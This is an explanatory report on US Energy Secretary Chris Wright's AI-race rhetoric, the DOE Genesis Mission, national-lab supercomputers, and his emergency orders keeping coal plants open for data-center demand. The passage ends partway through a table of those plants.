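# Energy Secretary Chris Wright on the AI race, national labs and AI power

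## Who is Chris Wright, and why does he call AI a second Manhattan Project?

Christopher Allen Wright, an American engineer and businessman, has been US Secretary of Energy since February 2025. He made his career in hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which forces fluid into rock to release oil and gas. His department, the Department of Energy (DOE), is responsible for energy policy, 17 national laboratories and the nuclear weapons stockpile. Wright describes the development of artificial intelligence as a race with China and compares it to the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He thinks the United States could lose this race for lack of electricity, because the data centers that train and run AI models use so much of it.

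### Career and confirmation

Wright grew up in Colorado and earned a mechanical engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1985. He did graduate work in electrical engineering at Berkeley and MIT, then went into oil and gas. In 1992 he co-founded Pinnacle Technologies, which mapped the cracks that fracking opens underground, and he ran it until Halliburton bought it in 2006. He founded the oilfield services company now called Liberty Energy in 2011.

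Under Wright, Liberty also invested in other kinds of energy. It bought a stake in Oklo, a developer of small nuclear reactors whose board Wright joined in 2024, and led an investment in the geothermal company Fervo Energy, according to Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026). In 2023 it paid $78 million for Siren Energy and launched an alternative fuel unit, an early step towards selling power as well as fracking. Wright resigned in February 2025, and Liberty made its deals to power data centers after that, under Ron Gusek, who now runs the company.

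The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources questioned Wright on January 15, 2025, his sixtieth birthday. He called the electricity grid the "most pressing problem" in energy, according to Rev's transcript, *Chris Wright Confirmation Hearing*. The fullest exchange on AI came when Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania described a plan for a summit of energy companies, AI companies and investors. Wright promised his support. "We want to build a new American industry in artificial intelligence," he said, adding that no new industry can grow without energy to support it. He described AI as a kind of manufacturing that produces intelligence.

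He was less specific in writing. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Questions for the Record Submitted to Mr. Christopher A. Wright* (2025), Senator Martin Heinrich asked how he would persuade companies to build data centers in the United States and run them on as much clean energy as possible. Wright answered that affordable, reliable and secure energy was essential to attracting them, but did not address the clean energy part of the question. He also promised to cut all ties to energy companies, including Oklo and Fervo. The Senate confirmed him on February 3, 59 to 38.

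### What an Energy Secretary controls

Wright directs the national laboratories, a large budget for research and loans, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal. Senator Tom Cotton estimated at the hearing that this agency takes almost half of the department's money. Wright also rules on exports of liquefied natural gas and can order a power plant to keep running in an emergency. But much of what AI companies want from the power system is outside his authority.

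But Wright cannot approve an ordinary new power plant. States decide on most of those, and state regulators set what households pay for power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, is independent of him. He can submit a proposal to it, as he did in October 2025 on connecting large electricity users to the grid, but the commissioners decide whether to adopt it.

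Wright is also vice chair of the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that coordinates energy policy between departments. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum chairs it. The position lets Wright weigh in on subjects such as drilling on federal land, which Burgum's department runs, but gives him no power over FERC or the states. Both men came into office with the same argument. The day after Wright's hearing, Burgum told senators that the country could lose the AI competition without more always-on electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Needs More Electricity to Win AI Race, Says Trump Energy Czar* (2025).

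### Energy addition and climate change

Wright held his views on energy long before he spoke about AI, and they explain much of his enthusiasm for data centers. He believes in what people in the industry call energy addition, the idea that new energy sources add to older ones rather than replace them, so policy should aim to increase the total supply. At the hearing he said he wanted energy from every source that "can add to our pile". As his main evidence, he told the committee that oil, gas and coal supplied a little over 80 percent of the world's energy when he was born and supply about the same share today, although total demand has grown enormously. He also makes a moral argument. By his count, about one billion people live with heating, cooling and motor transport, and the other seven billion want the same.

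Senator Angus King of Maine disputed Wright's account of the history. "You're a walking energy transition," he told Wright, since fracking had moved the United States towards natural gas. King had a point, as Wright himself told the committee that natural gas had done more than anything else to reduce American greenhouse gas emissions. It did so largely by replacing coal in power stations. The world has added energy sources, as Wright says, but within one country's electricity system a newer source can displace an older one fairly quickly.

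Wright had said that wind, solar and batteries supplied 2.6 percent of the world's primary energy in 2023. Heinrich disputed this in his written questions, citing Energy Institute data that put wind and solar at 6.0 percent. Most of the gap comes from different accounting methods. A coal plant with 40 percent efficiency uses 2.5 units of heat to produce each unit of electricity, while a solar farm burns no fuel. Heinrich gave the example of an economy that uses two units of electricity, one from coal and one from solar. Wright's method counts coal as 2.5 units and solar as 1, so solar's share is 1/3.5, or about 29 percent. The alternative credits solar with the fuel a thermal plant would have needed for the same output, so its share is 2.5/5, or 50 percent. Heinrich asked Wright which answer he would defend, and Wright replied that "it's complicated" and offered to discuss it in person.

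Wright's method is a fair way to measure how much fuel the world burns, but a poor guide to what could run a data center. Data centers use electricity, which by Wright's own figure is only about a fifth of the world's energy use. Heinrich told him that solar and wind already made half of the power at Heinrich's utility in New Mexico. Wright also objects that wind and solar may not produce power when demand peaks, and that objection does apply to data centers.

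Wright accepts that the planet is warming and that people are causing it, but he denies that this amounts to a crisis. At the hearing, held while wildfires burned in Los Angeles, he said that burning hydrocarbons had raised the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by 50 percent, and he explained how the gas makes it harder for the earth to shed heat. When Senator Alex Padilla read out an old post in which Wright had called the alarm over wildfires "hype", Wright said he stood by it. Six weeks later, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, he said that hurricanes, floods, droughts and storms had become neither more frequent nor more intense. WUOT's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025), a local radio report of that visit, contrasts this with a 2023 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that extreme events driven by human-caused warming had exposed millions of people to life-threatening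 situations. In *What Chris Wright Gets Wrong*, the environmental group NRDC accuses him of using "cherry-picked data".

Much of his case rests on comparing climate change with other problems. In a late 2025 interview for TIME, *Why Trump's Energy Secretary Wants Data Centers to Cover the U.S*, he told Chow that climate change was not "remotely close" to the world's biggest problem and named starvation, public health, education and free trade as larger ones. In his written answers to the Senate, he argued that most deaths from extreme weather happen in poor countries that lack energy, so expanding access to energy saves lives even in a warmer world.

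If more energy generally makes people better off, and emissions do real but modest damage, then a large new use of electricity such as AI is good news as long as it produces something valuable. Wright told Chow that, after heating, "maybe the second-highest use of energy is going to be to generate intelligence." He doubted that AI would raise world energy demand very much, but said he would "absolutely" still be in favour if it did.

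The weakest part of Wright's argument is his estimate that climate damage will be "modest". At the hearing, King asked him what would happen if he was wrong and something drastic occurred, such as a change in the Atlantic currents that keep northern Europe habitable. Wright agreed that the risk belonged in the calculation, and said that energy technologies that are cheaper and emit less are wins "in all scenarios". That answers the objection for geothermal and nuclear power, but not for the coal plants he also wants to keep open for data centers. The argument for those still depends on his estimate of climate damage being about right.

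### The race with China

Wright began using the Manhattan Project comparison within three weeks of taking office, on a tour of the laboratories that had built the bomb. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, on February 24, 2025, he stood outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house and called AI "the next Manhattan Project". Laskey, in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*, quotes him as saying, "It's equally harrowing if we end up second and behind in AI." He said AI would change defence, economics and science. The next day, while visiting Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, he said it was critical that the United States "wins this war, wins this competition", as Grover (2025) reported for NM Political Report.

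At Oak Ridge on February 28, with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman beside him, Wright named China as the opponent. He said it had huge resources and was "massively focused" on AI, and that without bold moves "we will lose Manhattan Project 2". To explain the historical comparison, he asked the audience to imagine a world where the Nazis had got atomic weapons before the United States, as Biefeldt (2025) reports in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright visits ORNL*. Biefeldt also mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that had come out the month before and rivalled American ones, but this example is the reporter's and not part of Wright's quoted remarks. Wright linked AI to his own department by saying that to win the AI arms race, "we have to win the energy race".

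Wright then began using the comparison as a slogan. He used it in March at a DOE research summit near Washington, according to The Washington Times (2025). In a video posted in May, he said the country had to win the AI race "just like we did Manhattan Project". In July, on the day of the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit in Pittsburgh, which McCormick had described to him in January, he wrote that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project". The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported that President Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centers and energy at the summit, from 20 companies including Google and Blackstone.

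In 2026 he spoke more about the grid. At the AI+ Expo in Washington on May 7, he said that over 20 years the country had tripled its oil production and doubled its natural gas production while electricity production barely grew. Unless the grid can grow faster, he said, "we're going to slow down AI". NVIDIA, whose vice president Ian Buck shared the stage, reported these remarks in *Powering the Next American Century*. At the tenth Global Energy Forum, he again said he wanted to make sure that "the United States, not China, leads in AI", and called this important for national security, according to Texas Scorecard's *US Energy Secretary*.

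Put together, the speeches make an argument of roughly this form:

1. AI will change defence, the economy and science about as much as nuclear weapons changed war.
2. China is competing to lead in AI, and for the United States to come second would be a disaster.
3. AI needs a great deal of electricity, and American electricity supply has hardly grown in 20 years.
4. The main obstacles to faster growth are rules and political decisions, which government can change.
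5. Therefore the government should clear the way for as much new electricity as possible, as fast as possible.

The claim about electricity has the broadest support. In October 2026, former officials from the Trump, Biden and Obama administrations warned that the country could lose a technological and industrial race with China unless Congress passed a sweeping bill on energy permits. Political Wire's *U.S. Risks Losing Tech Race Without Energy Push* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that China has put energy infrastructure at the centre of its industrial strategy, while American projects face long delays. But the race argument does little to settle which kind of power to build. The former officials complain about transmission lines, which would carry wind and solar power as readily as gas, so someone could accept all five steps of the argument and still disagree with Wright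 about coal.

### How good is the comparison?

The government paid for the Manhattan Project, kept it secret and owned its single product. In an op-ed for the Albuquerque Journal, *New Mexico's National Labs Will Play an Essential Role*, Wright (2025) described it as a "frantic, secret, patriotic effort". American AI, by contrast, comes mostly from private companies that sell it to the public, and no single product would complete the work. The $92 billion in Pittsburgh was private money. The nearest thing to a state programme is the Genesis Mission, DOE's effort to apply AI to scientific research, and even that relies on companies such as NVIDIA for its machines.

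Wright also wants the government to play a different role from the one it had in 1942. At Oak Ridge he said that it should help industry "run fast and hard, not put barriers in the way", whereas General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, commanded the industry that built the bomb. The comparison conveys urgency and gives the laboratories fair credit, but it offers little guidance on how to organise the work or who should be in charge of the result.

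It is also unclear where the AI race ends. The atomic race visibly ended in July 1945, when a test bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert, though the American lead lasted only until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In his quoted remarks, Wright names no equivalent event for AI. He treats winning and leading as the same thing, but a country can lead one year and trail the next. If the United States must defend its lead forever, energy measures that would be temporary in a race with an end could be justified indefinitely.

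The danger of a Nazi atomic bomb was obvious, but Wright has described the consequences of losing the AI race in very different terms. At Los Alamos, he called second place "harrowing" and mentioned defence before any other field. In 2026, according to Shale Magazine, he warned that other countries will get the data centers if the United States cannot build energy infrastructure quickly. That would be a serious industrial loss, of a kind the country has suffered before, but far less dangerous than a Nazi bomb. The argument for emergency action depends on the military threat, which Wright has asserted more than he has explained.

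By late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. A critic can take this as a warning that a race can outlast the reason for it. A defender can answer that nobody could have known this in 1942, and that waiting to find out would have been reckless. The defender can add that China's AI industry is real, since its companies release models that anyone can test. On this point Wright has a stronger case for a race than Roosevelt had.

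Some of the criticism of him is just partisan. *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*, from the left-wing site Daily Kos, called the May video "atomically out of touch" and accused him of forgetting part of the project's history. A more serious objection is that talk of a race could help produce one. If American and Chinese developers both believe that second place is a catastrophe, each has a reason to skimp on testing and to distrust any offer of mutual restraint, and each can point to the other's haste as justification. Everyone would then end up with less safe systems than they would have chosen on their own.

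Wright's best reply is that the United States cannot end the competition by not talking about it. China made its energy investments for its own reasons, and a country short of electricity would have less to bargain with if it ever wanted to negotiate limits. Wright can also argue that the electricity is worth having anyway. He told the Oak Ridge audience that the country needed it "not just for AI, but for reshoring of manufacturing", and factories and households could still use it if the race turned out to be a mistaken idea. This seems right as a defence of building more, but it is weaker as a defence of building at any price, because without the race there is much less reason to hurry, and haste makes some of the choices expensive.

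### Dangers from AI itself

"Is AI going to be disruptive? Of course," Wright said at the AI+ Expo in May 2026, according to The National's *AI will be 'disruptive' but promises larger positives, US energy secretary says* (2026). He added that the benefits would be "massively larger" than the harms. At the same event he said that AI has no passions of its own, that it "supercharges humans", and that "it does not replace you". He called the evidence for large net benefits compelling. As an example, he told Chow he hopes that AI will help turn many fatal cancers into manageable conditions within a few years. This example does not address what happens to workers whose jobs the software can do.

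Misuse came up at least indirectly during his confirmation. Heinrich observed in a written question that AI would broaden "access to knowledge that was previously only available to a few experts", which is worrying in the context of national security science. He then asked how Wright would help the laboratories lead in AI for science and defence. Wright mentioned scientific breakthroughs and "other societal advancements", and promised to look for ways to support the laboratories. When Senator Maria Cantwell raised AI and quantum computing at the hearing, Wright talked about cybersecurity and described the threat as foreign infiltration of American systems.

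In April 2026 Wright told a House budget hearing that the country was "going very negative on AI, and this is a risk", referring to public opposition. FedScoop's *Energy secretary sees 'growing' opposition to AI as 'very real' risk* quotes him as saying that stopping the development and investment would be "a loss to America". He was answering people who object to data centers and electricity bills, not those who want to slow AI down because they think it unsafe. None of these remarks deals with loss of human control over AI, or with the 2026 AI security incidents and calls for a slowdown, so they don't show what he thinks about either.

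## What has he done with the national laboratories and federal land?

On February 28, 2025, while Wright was warning about China at Oak Ridge, scientists at nine national laboratories took part in what OpenAI and the laboratories called the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), more than 1,000 scientists tried leading models on research problems, evaluated the answers and helped to improve future systems. The arrangement was sensible, because the scientists got to use the models and OpenAI got feedback from experts who can spot subtle mistakes in nuclear physics. Wright also announced that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply power for AI, the Tennessee radio station WPLN reported.

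### The Genesis Mission

Nine months later the laboratories' work on AI became a presidential programme. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363, which he signed on November 24, 2025. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) carries the full text. It starts from the claim that the federal government holds the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. Wright's task is to make that data usable for AI and to connect it with the other things a researcher needs, in one system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is supposed to join:

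- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- scientific data from government, companies, open sources and simulations
- foundation models (large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences
- AI agents that explore designs, evaluate results and automate routine work
- software for simulation, prediction and design
- robotic laboratories and production equipment

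Suppose a chemist wants a magnet that needs less of a scarce metal. An AI agent could search old measurements, simulate likely compounds and send the best few to a robotic laboratory. The new measurements would then improve the model for the next round. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, calls such cycles "closed, self-reinforcing loops", according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

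Wright is responsible for the mission within DOE, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission day to day.

The order set Wright six deadlines. Most concern internal reviews that he does not have to publish, so outsiders can check only two with any confidence. DOE published 26 national challenges in February 2026, more than the required 20, and the list had grown to 33 by July, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The platform was first shown publicly on July 22, at the Genesis Mission Summit in Washington.

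| Due | Task | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges | DOE published 26 in February, after White House review |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify available computing | Order requires no publication |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose first datasets and models, and plan for more | Order requires no publication |
| July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories | Order requires no publication |
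| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on one challenge | DOE showed a recorded demonstration on July 22 |
| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president | Order requires no publication |

Whether Wright met the August deadline depends on how strictly one reads the order, which called for an "initial operating capability" on at least one challenge. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit* that the audience saw a pre-recorded video. Researchers will sign in through their own institutions, reach companies' AI models through a "Model Access Gateway", and connect them to laboratory data, simulation agents and their own tools. A video cannot show how well the platform works on a problem that the presenters did not choose. DOE has since offered access to the 342 institutions in its first round of projects, and their use of the platform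 will be a better test.

### Partners, money and projects

In December 2025 DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists AMD, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and CoreWeave among them. To sign a memorandum, a company needed only to have expressed interest or to already have a relevant project with DOE.

The commitments became more concrete in 2026. In July the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in support from a consortium that included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. By November the consortium had about 70 members and industry had committed $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Much of this support is computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Companies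 set their own prices for these, so the support probably costs them less than its stated value.

DOE awarded the first large sum of public money, $320 million, in December 2025. It came from Trump's tax and spending law of that year and from other DOE funds, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Most of the money went to the national laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne received $30 million for a consortium that builds scientific AI models. Oak Ridge leads the American Science Cloud, which provides the computing infrastructure.

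DOE then offered $293 million in March 2026 to teams that would work on the national challenges. By July other agencies had joined, and the White House put total federal commitments at more than $5 billion. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion the year after. The National Science Foundation announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets that AI can use. Next year's share of the money still depends on Congress.

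Wright announced the first 278 Genesis Mission projects on July 22 and called them "the very best of our nation's scientific enterprise". Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department warned that selection did not yet guarantee funding, since it could still end negotiations with any team.

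Phase I teams get a modest sum and nine months to show that an idea works, while Phase II teams are larger and get three years. In October DOE chose 12 more Phase II projects, worth a combined $159 million, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects across both phases. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several of them. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate its demonstration fusion machine, a team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models on it, and Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

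Including the $60 million award DOE announced in July, Phase II projects total $219 million, about three quarters of the $293 million DOE offered in March. Either DOE has since added money or the roughly 280 smaller projects are sharing only the remaining $74 million. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) notes that DOE gave no total for the July awards.

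The timetable also explains why the mission has few scientific results so far. A nine-month project that started after July 2026 will finish in spring 2027 at the earliest. According to NVIDIA, Wright said in May that success after 12 months would mean "deliverables that we're going to point to" in fusion, materials and grid connection. The much bigger official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. It is hard to know how to measure that. Counting papers would be easy but unreliable, because AI makes them easier to write.

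DOE's October announcement uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier announcements used "AI." Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* explains that this means what people commonly call artificial intelligence. The term can mislead because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and the Genesis projects don't depend on such a system.

### An example: Prometheus

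Prometheus is a $60 million project to make nuclear reactors faster and cheaper to build. Idaho National Laboratory leads it, with three other national laboratories, four universities and more than 20 companies.

The team is turning records from decades of DOE nuclear research into a searchable knowledge base for AI agents, so that new reactors do not have to be designed from scratch. According to Argonne National Laboratory, engineering agents will pass design changes between specialists, licensing agents will use past regulatory decisions to review new designs, and monitoring agents will follow construction. Operations agents will handle routine tasks in a finished plant and alert a human when a decision is complex.

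The laboratories can also test the results on real equipment, including Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. Argonne reports that the team has built the first digital twin of an operating reactor, meaning a computer model that mirrors a particular machine. An AI has controlled a simulated small reactor, and the team has put AI-designed hardware into an active test reactor. Some engineering analyses that used to take days now take hours.

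The team wants to cut design and licensing time to a tenth, manufacturing time to a third and total deployment time by half. Meeting the first two targets could be enough to meet the third. For example, if a reactor needs four years for design and licensing, three for manufacturing and three for construction on site, meeting the first two targets would cut the total from ten years to 4.4, even with construction time unchanged.

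The licensing target looks the hardest, because the team does not control licensing decisions. An agent can draft an application in hours, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to decide whether the reactor is safe, and faster drafting could give its reviewers more to read. Idaho National Laboratory plans to compare every claimed improvement with a baseline from before the AI tools were introduced, and to publish the tests so that others can repeat them and check the results. The production version of the platform is due by March 2027.

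Companies have committed more than $200 million to Prometheus, including over $30 million in cash. Those that contribute at least $10 million get a seat on the board of the consortium that shapes the project's priorities. That should keep the software useful to industry, but it also gives firms that need licences a say in a tool that prepares licence applications. Wright used to sit on the board of Oklo, one of the partners.

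### The supercomputers

In October 2025 DOE announced a series of new machines with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

| Laboratory | Machine | Chips | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell | Installation under way, May 2026 |
| Argonne | Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia, now from the Vera Rubin generation | Planned, May 2026 |
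| Oak Ridge | Lux | AMD MI355X | Running, November 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | Discovery | AMD | Announced, October 2025 |
| Los Alamos | Mission and Vision | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Announced, October 2025 |

Amir (2026) reports in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux is the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. This suggests that Equinox, which DOE expected in 2026, was not yet in service in late November. Lux entered the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between DOE and AMD.

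DOE used to buy its supercomputers outright. A DOE official told Reuters in October 2025 that under the AMD deal, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, DOE would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing time. This arrangement gets machines built without waiting for Congress to pay the whole price, but government scientists give up part of the computing time, and the deal's value to them depends on how much. For the Argonne project, Oracle also agreed to give DOE researchers immediate access to Nvidia chips elsewhere while the new machines were being built, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*.

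Solstice would be by far the largest machine. Ian Buck of Nvidia said in May that it would reach 5,000 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), five times the TOP500 list combined. That comparison is misleading because the TOP500 measures calculations with long, precise numbers, which many physics simulations need, while AI chips reach such totals with much shorter ones. Solstice could be excellent for training scientific models but a smaller advance for simulating a nuclear weapon or the climate.

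### Data centers on federal land

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, called for data centers on federal land. It also called for DOE and other agencies to build secure computing environments for restricted federal data, invest in automated laboratories and create test beds for AI systems. Genesis has since taken up much of the scientific work, but these tasks are open-ended and none is clearly finished. Progress is easiest to check on the federal land.

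DOE listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and hoped data centers could be operating by the end of 2027. On July 24, the day after Trump ordered agencies to authorize such projects, it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah uranium enrichment site in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Developers can lease the land but must bring private money and their own power, according to Lyons-Burt (2026) in *Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?*.

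By October 2026, partners had been named for two of the four sites. In July, the National Nuclear Security Administration, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. Amentum plans a data center of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, with two gigawatts of generation on site. The power would come first from gas and later from advanced nuclear.

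Progress has been slow. It took a year to get from choosing the site to choosing a company to negotiate with, and construction is still some way off. Savannah River has no lease yet, so the original goal of operating by the end of 2027 looks out of reach there. Federal ownership solves only the problem of finding land. A developer must also obtain turbines, chips and financing, which Wright cannot produce by order.

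### Weapons research and dangerous knowledge

AI companies were already working with the nuclear weapons laboratories when Wright arrived. In January 2025, days before his confirmation, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Genesis extends this kind of work. The National Nuclear Security Administration develops classified AI under the mission, according to ExecutiveGov. The challenges DOE added in July 2026 include using AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components. Other national security challenges involve detecting nuclear threats and preventing proliferation.

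The July challenge concerns only designing a component, which is far removed from deciding to use a weapon. The more immediate risk is that the agent makes an error nobody catches because it works faster than the people who check it.

The laboratories also test whether AI models could help someone build a weapon. In these adversarial tests, experts try to get dangerous answers out of a model. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the subjects tested, along with cyberattacks on the power grid. DOE is well placed to run the nuclear tests because judging whether an answer would help a bomb maker may require secret knowledge that AI companies are not allowed to have. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built with the nuclear agency to identify dangerous nuclear conversations. The filter was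 about 96 percent accurate in early tests.

All this addresses misuse by people but does much less about a model that pursues its own aims, a danger Wright has said little about. DOE also has a conflict of interest, because it tests models from an industry that supplies its supercomputers and much of the support for Genesis. Few others could do the testing, so it should continue, but the conflict is a good reason to publish as much of the results as secrecy allows.

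### The research budget

Wright's ambitions for science fit poorly with the administration's budgets. Its request for fiscal 2026 would have cut DOE's Office of Science, which funds most of the laboratories' basic research, from about $8.2 billion to $7.1 billion. It would also have cut the office for energy efficiency and renewable energy by about three quarters. The administration said the science cut would reduce climate research while protecting AI, quantum computing and fusion. Congress instead gave the Office of Science about $8.4 billion in January 2026, slightly more than before.

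For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a DOE office of AI and quantum computing. Both chambers rejected that request, Wilkinson reports, and a Senate draft in November recommended at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Gil told her the mission was "limited by funding". He also wants Congress to write Genesis into law so it can outlast the administration, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

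Critics object that AI cannot make up for cuts elsewhere in science. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, argues that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The objection is strong on the mission's own terms, because scientific models learn from measurements, which require funding for instruments and staff. A defender could reply that AI will get more from each measurement, so a smaller budget might buy as much science as before. That may be true, but the projects that could show it have barely begun.

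DOE's own budget is also in dispute. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis. Even if he is right, Genesis will leave less money for everything else if it grows while the budget stays flat. In late November, DOE was running on temporary funding at the 2026 level, and Congress had until December 11 to agree on a replacement.

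## How does he plan to supply power for AI data centers?

American data centers had about 50 gigawatts of capacity online at the end of 2025, according to Developments Today's *FERC Snapshot Shows 50 GW of Data Centers Online*. That is roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, though data centers rarely draw their full capacity. Capacity has grown fastest in the territory of MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. It has risen 43 percent a year there since 2020, a rate that would increase it sixfold in five years.

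Forecasts vary a lot. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Wright's department oversees, estimated in 2024 that data centers had used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Clean Power Press (2026) reports that MISO expects another 8 to 14 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 and 2027, and that in MISO's middle scenario data centers use about a fifth of the region's electricity by 2030. MISO cautions that this depends on whether the AI industry makes money. Developers also tend to approach several utilities about the same project, so forecasters can count it more than once.

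### The July 2025 reliability report

DOE published its own assessment of the grid in July 2025. Its analysts simulated 2030 hour by hour, using weather from past years, and counted the hours when a region would run short of power. They assumed that data centers would add 50 gigawatts of demand, about half of the growth in peak demand, and that owners would close 104 gigawatts of existing plants. For new supply, they counted only projects that were already well advanced. Under these assumptions, hours of shortage rise from about 8 a year to more than 800, the basis for DOE's headline claim that the risk of outages could grow a hundredfold.

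The analysts also modeled a case with no plant closures and still found about 270 hours of shortage. By DOE's own numbers, keeping every old plant open would remove about two thirds of the projected shortage, but the rest would still be more than 30 times today's level. The country would have to build a lot of new supply either way.

Attorneys general from nine states called the report arbitrary and asked DOE to reconsider it before using it to justify emergency orders. The report's weakest part is its treatment of supply. It leaves out many projects that could be running by 2030 but were not yet well advanced in mid-2025, while assuming that all the new data centers would arrive. In practice, a utility short of power can make a data center wait. The report is useful as a warning of what could happen if nobody reacted, but it isn't a forecast.

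### The emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run during a war or an emergency. The law's examples of an emergency include "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" and a shortage of generating plants. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last only 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it. Lavelle writes in *Trump admin defends its coal must-run orders in court* that earlier secretaries used this power occasionally, mostly during storms and other disasters.

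Wright has used it to stop plants from retiring. On May 23, 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, he ordered it to stay available. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, had announced the closure in 2021, and the state regulator and MISO had approved it. Wright cited a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that assesses the grid, that MISO was at elevated risk of running low on reserves that summer. He added that Michigan and the wider region had already lost many plants and that new ones were not making up for the loss. But the MISO auction results he cited also "demonstrated sufficient capacity" for the year.

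None of these reasons involved AI. DOE tied the first order to President Trump's January 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency, the American Public Power Association reported. The orders began citing AI directly with the second, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025), which Wright issued that August. In it, he quoted an April 2025 executive order in which Trump blamed surging demand partly on AI data centers, and he called their growth "a new and unexpected source of load growth".

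Some of his evidence for this was poor. Wright wrote that more than 20 AI companies operate in Michigan, citing a web page that lists the top 21. A software company on such a list may use no more electricity than any other office. His much better example was Consumers Energy itself, which had agreed to supply one gigawatt to a single new data center and had another nine gigawatts of possible demand in its pipeline. He repeated both examples in May 2026 in the fifth order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-22*.

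Wright's best argument is that the region may need Campbell's power before new plants can replace it. A survey by MISO and its member states projected a possible surplus in summer 2026, then a shortfall of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027 that would grow to 8.2 gigawatts by 2030. New plants on MISO's fast track were at least three years away, and buyers of gas turbines faced waits of one to seven years. Campbell's 1.42 gigawatts would almost exactly cover the 2027 shortfall, and a coal plant is hard to restart once its owner has closed it. These are good reasons for Michigan to reconsider the closing date, but weaker grounds for declaring an emergency, because the shortfall was two years away.

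By summer 2026 Wright had issued such orders for seven plants. The capacities below come from his orders, the trade magazine POWER and the energy research institute IEEFA.

| Plant | State | Fuel | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell | Michigan | Coal | 1,420 |
| Schahfer, units 17 and 18 | Indiana | Coal | 847 |
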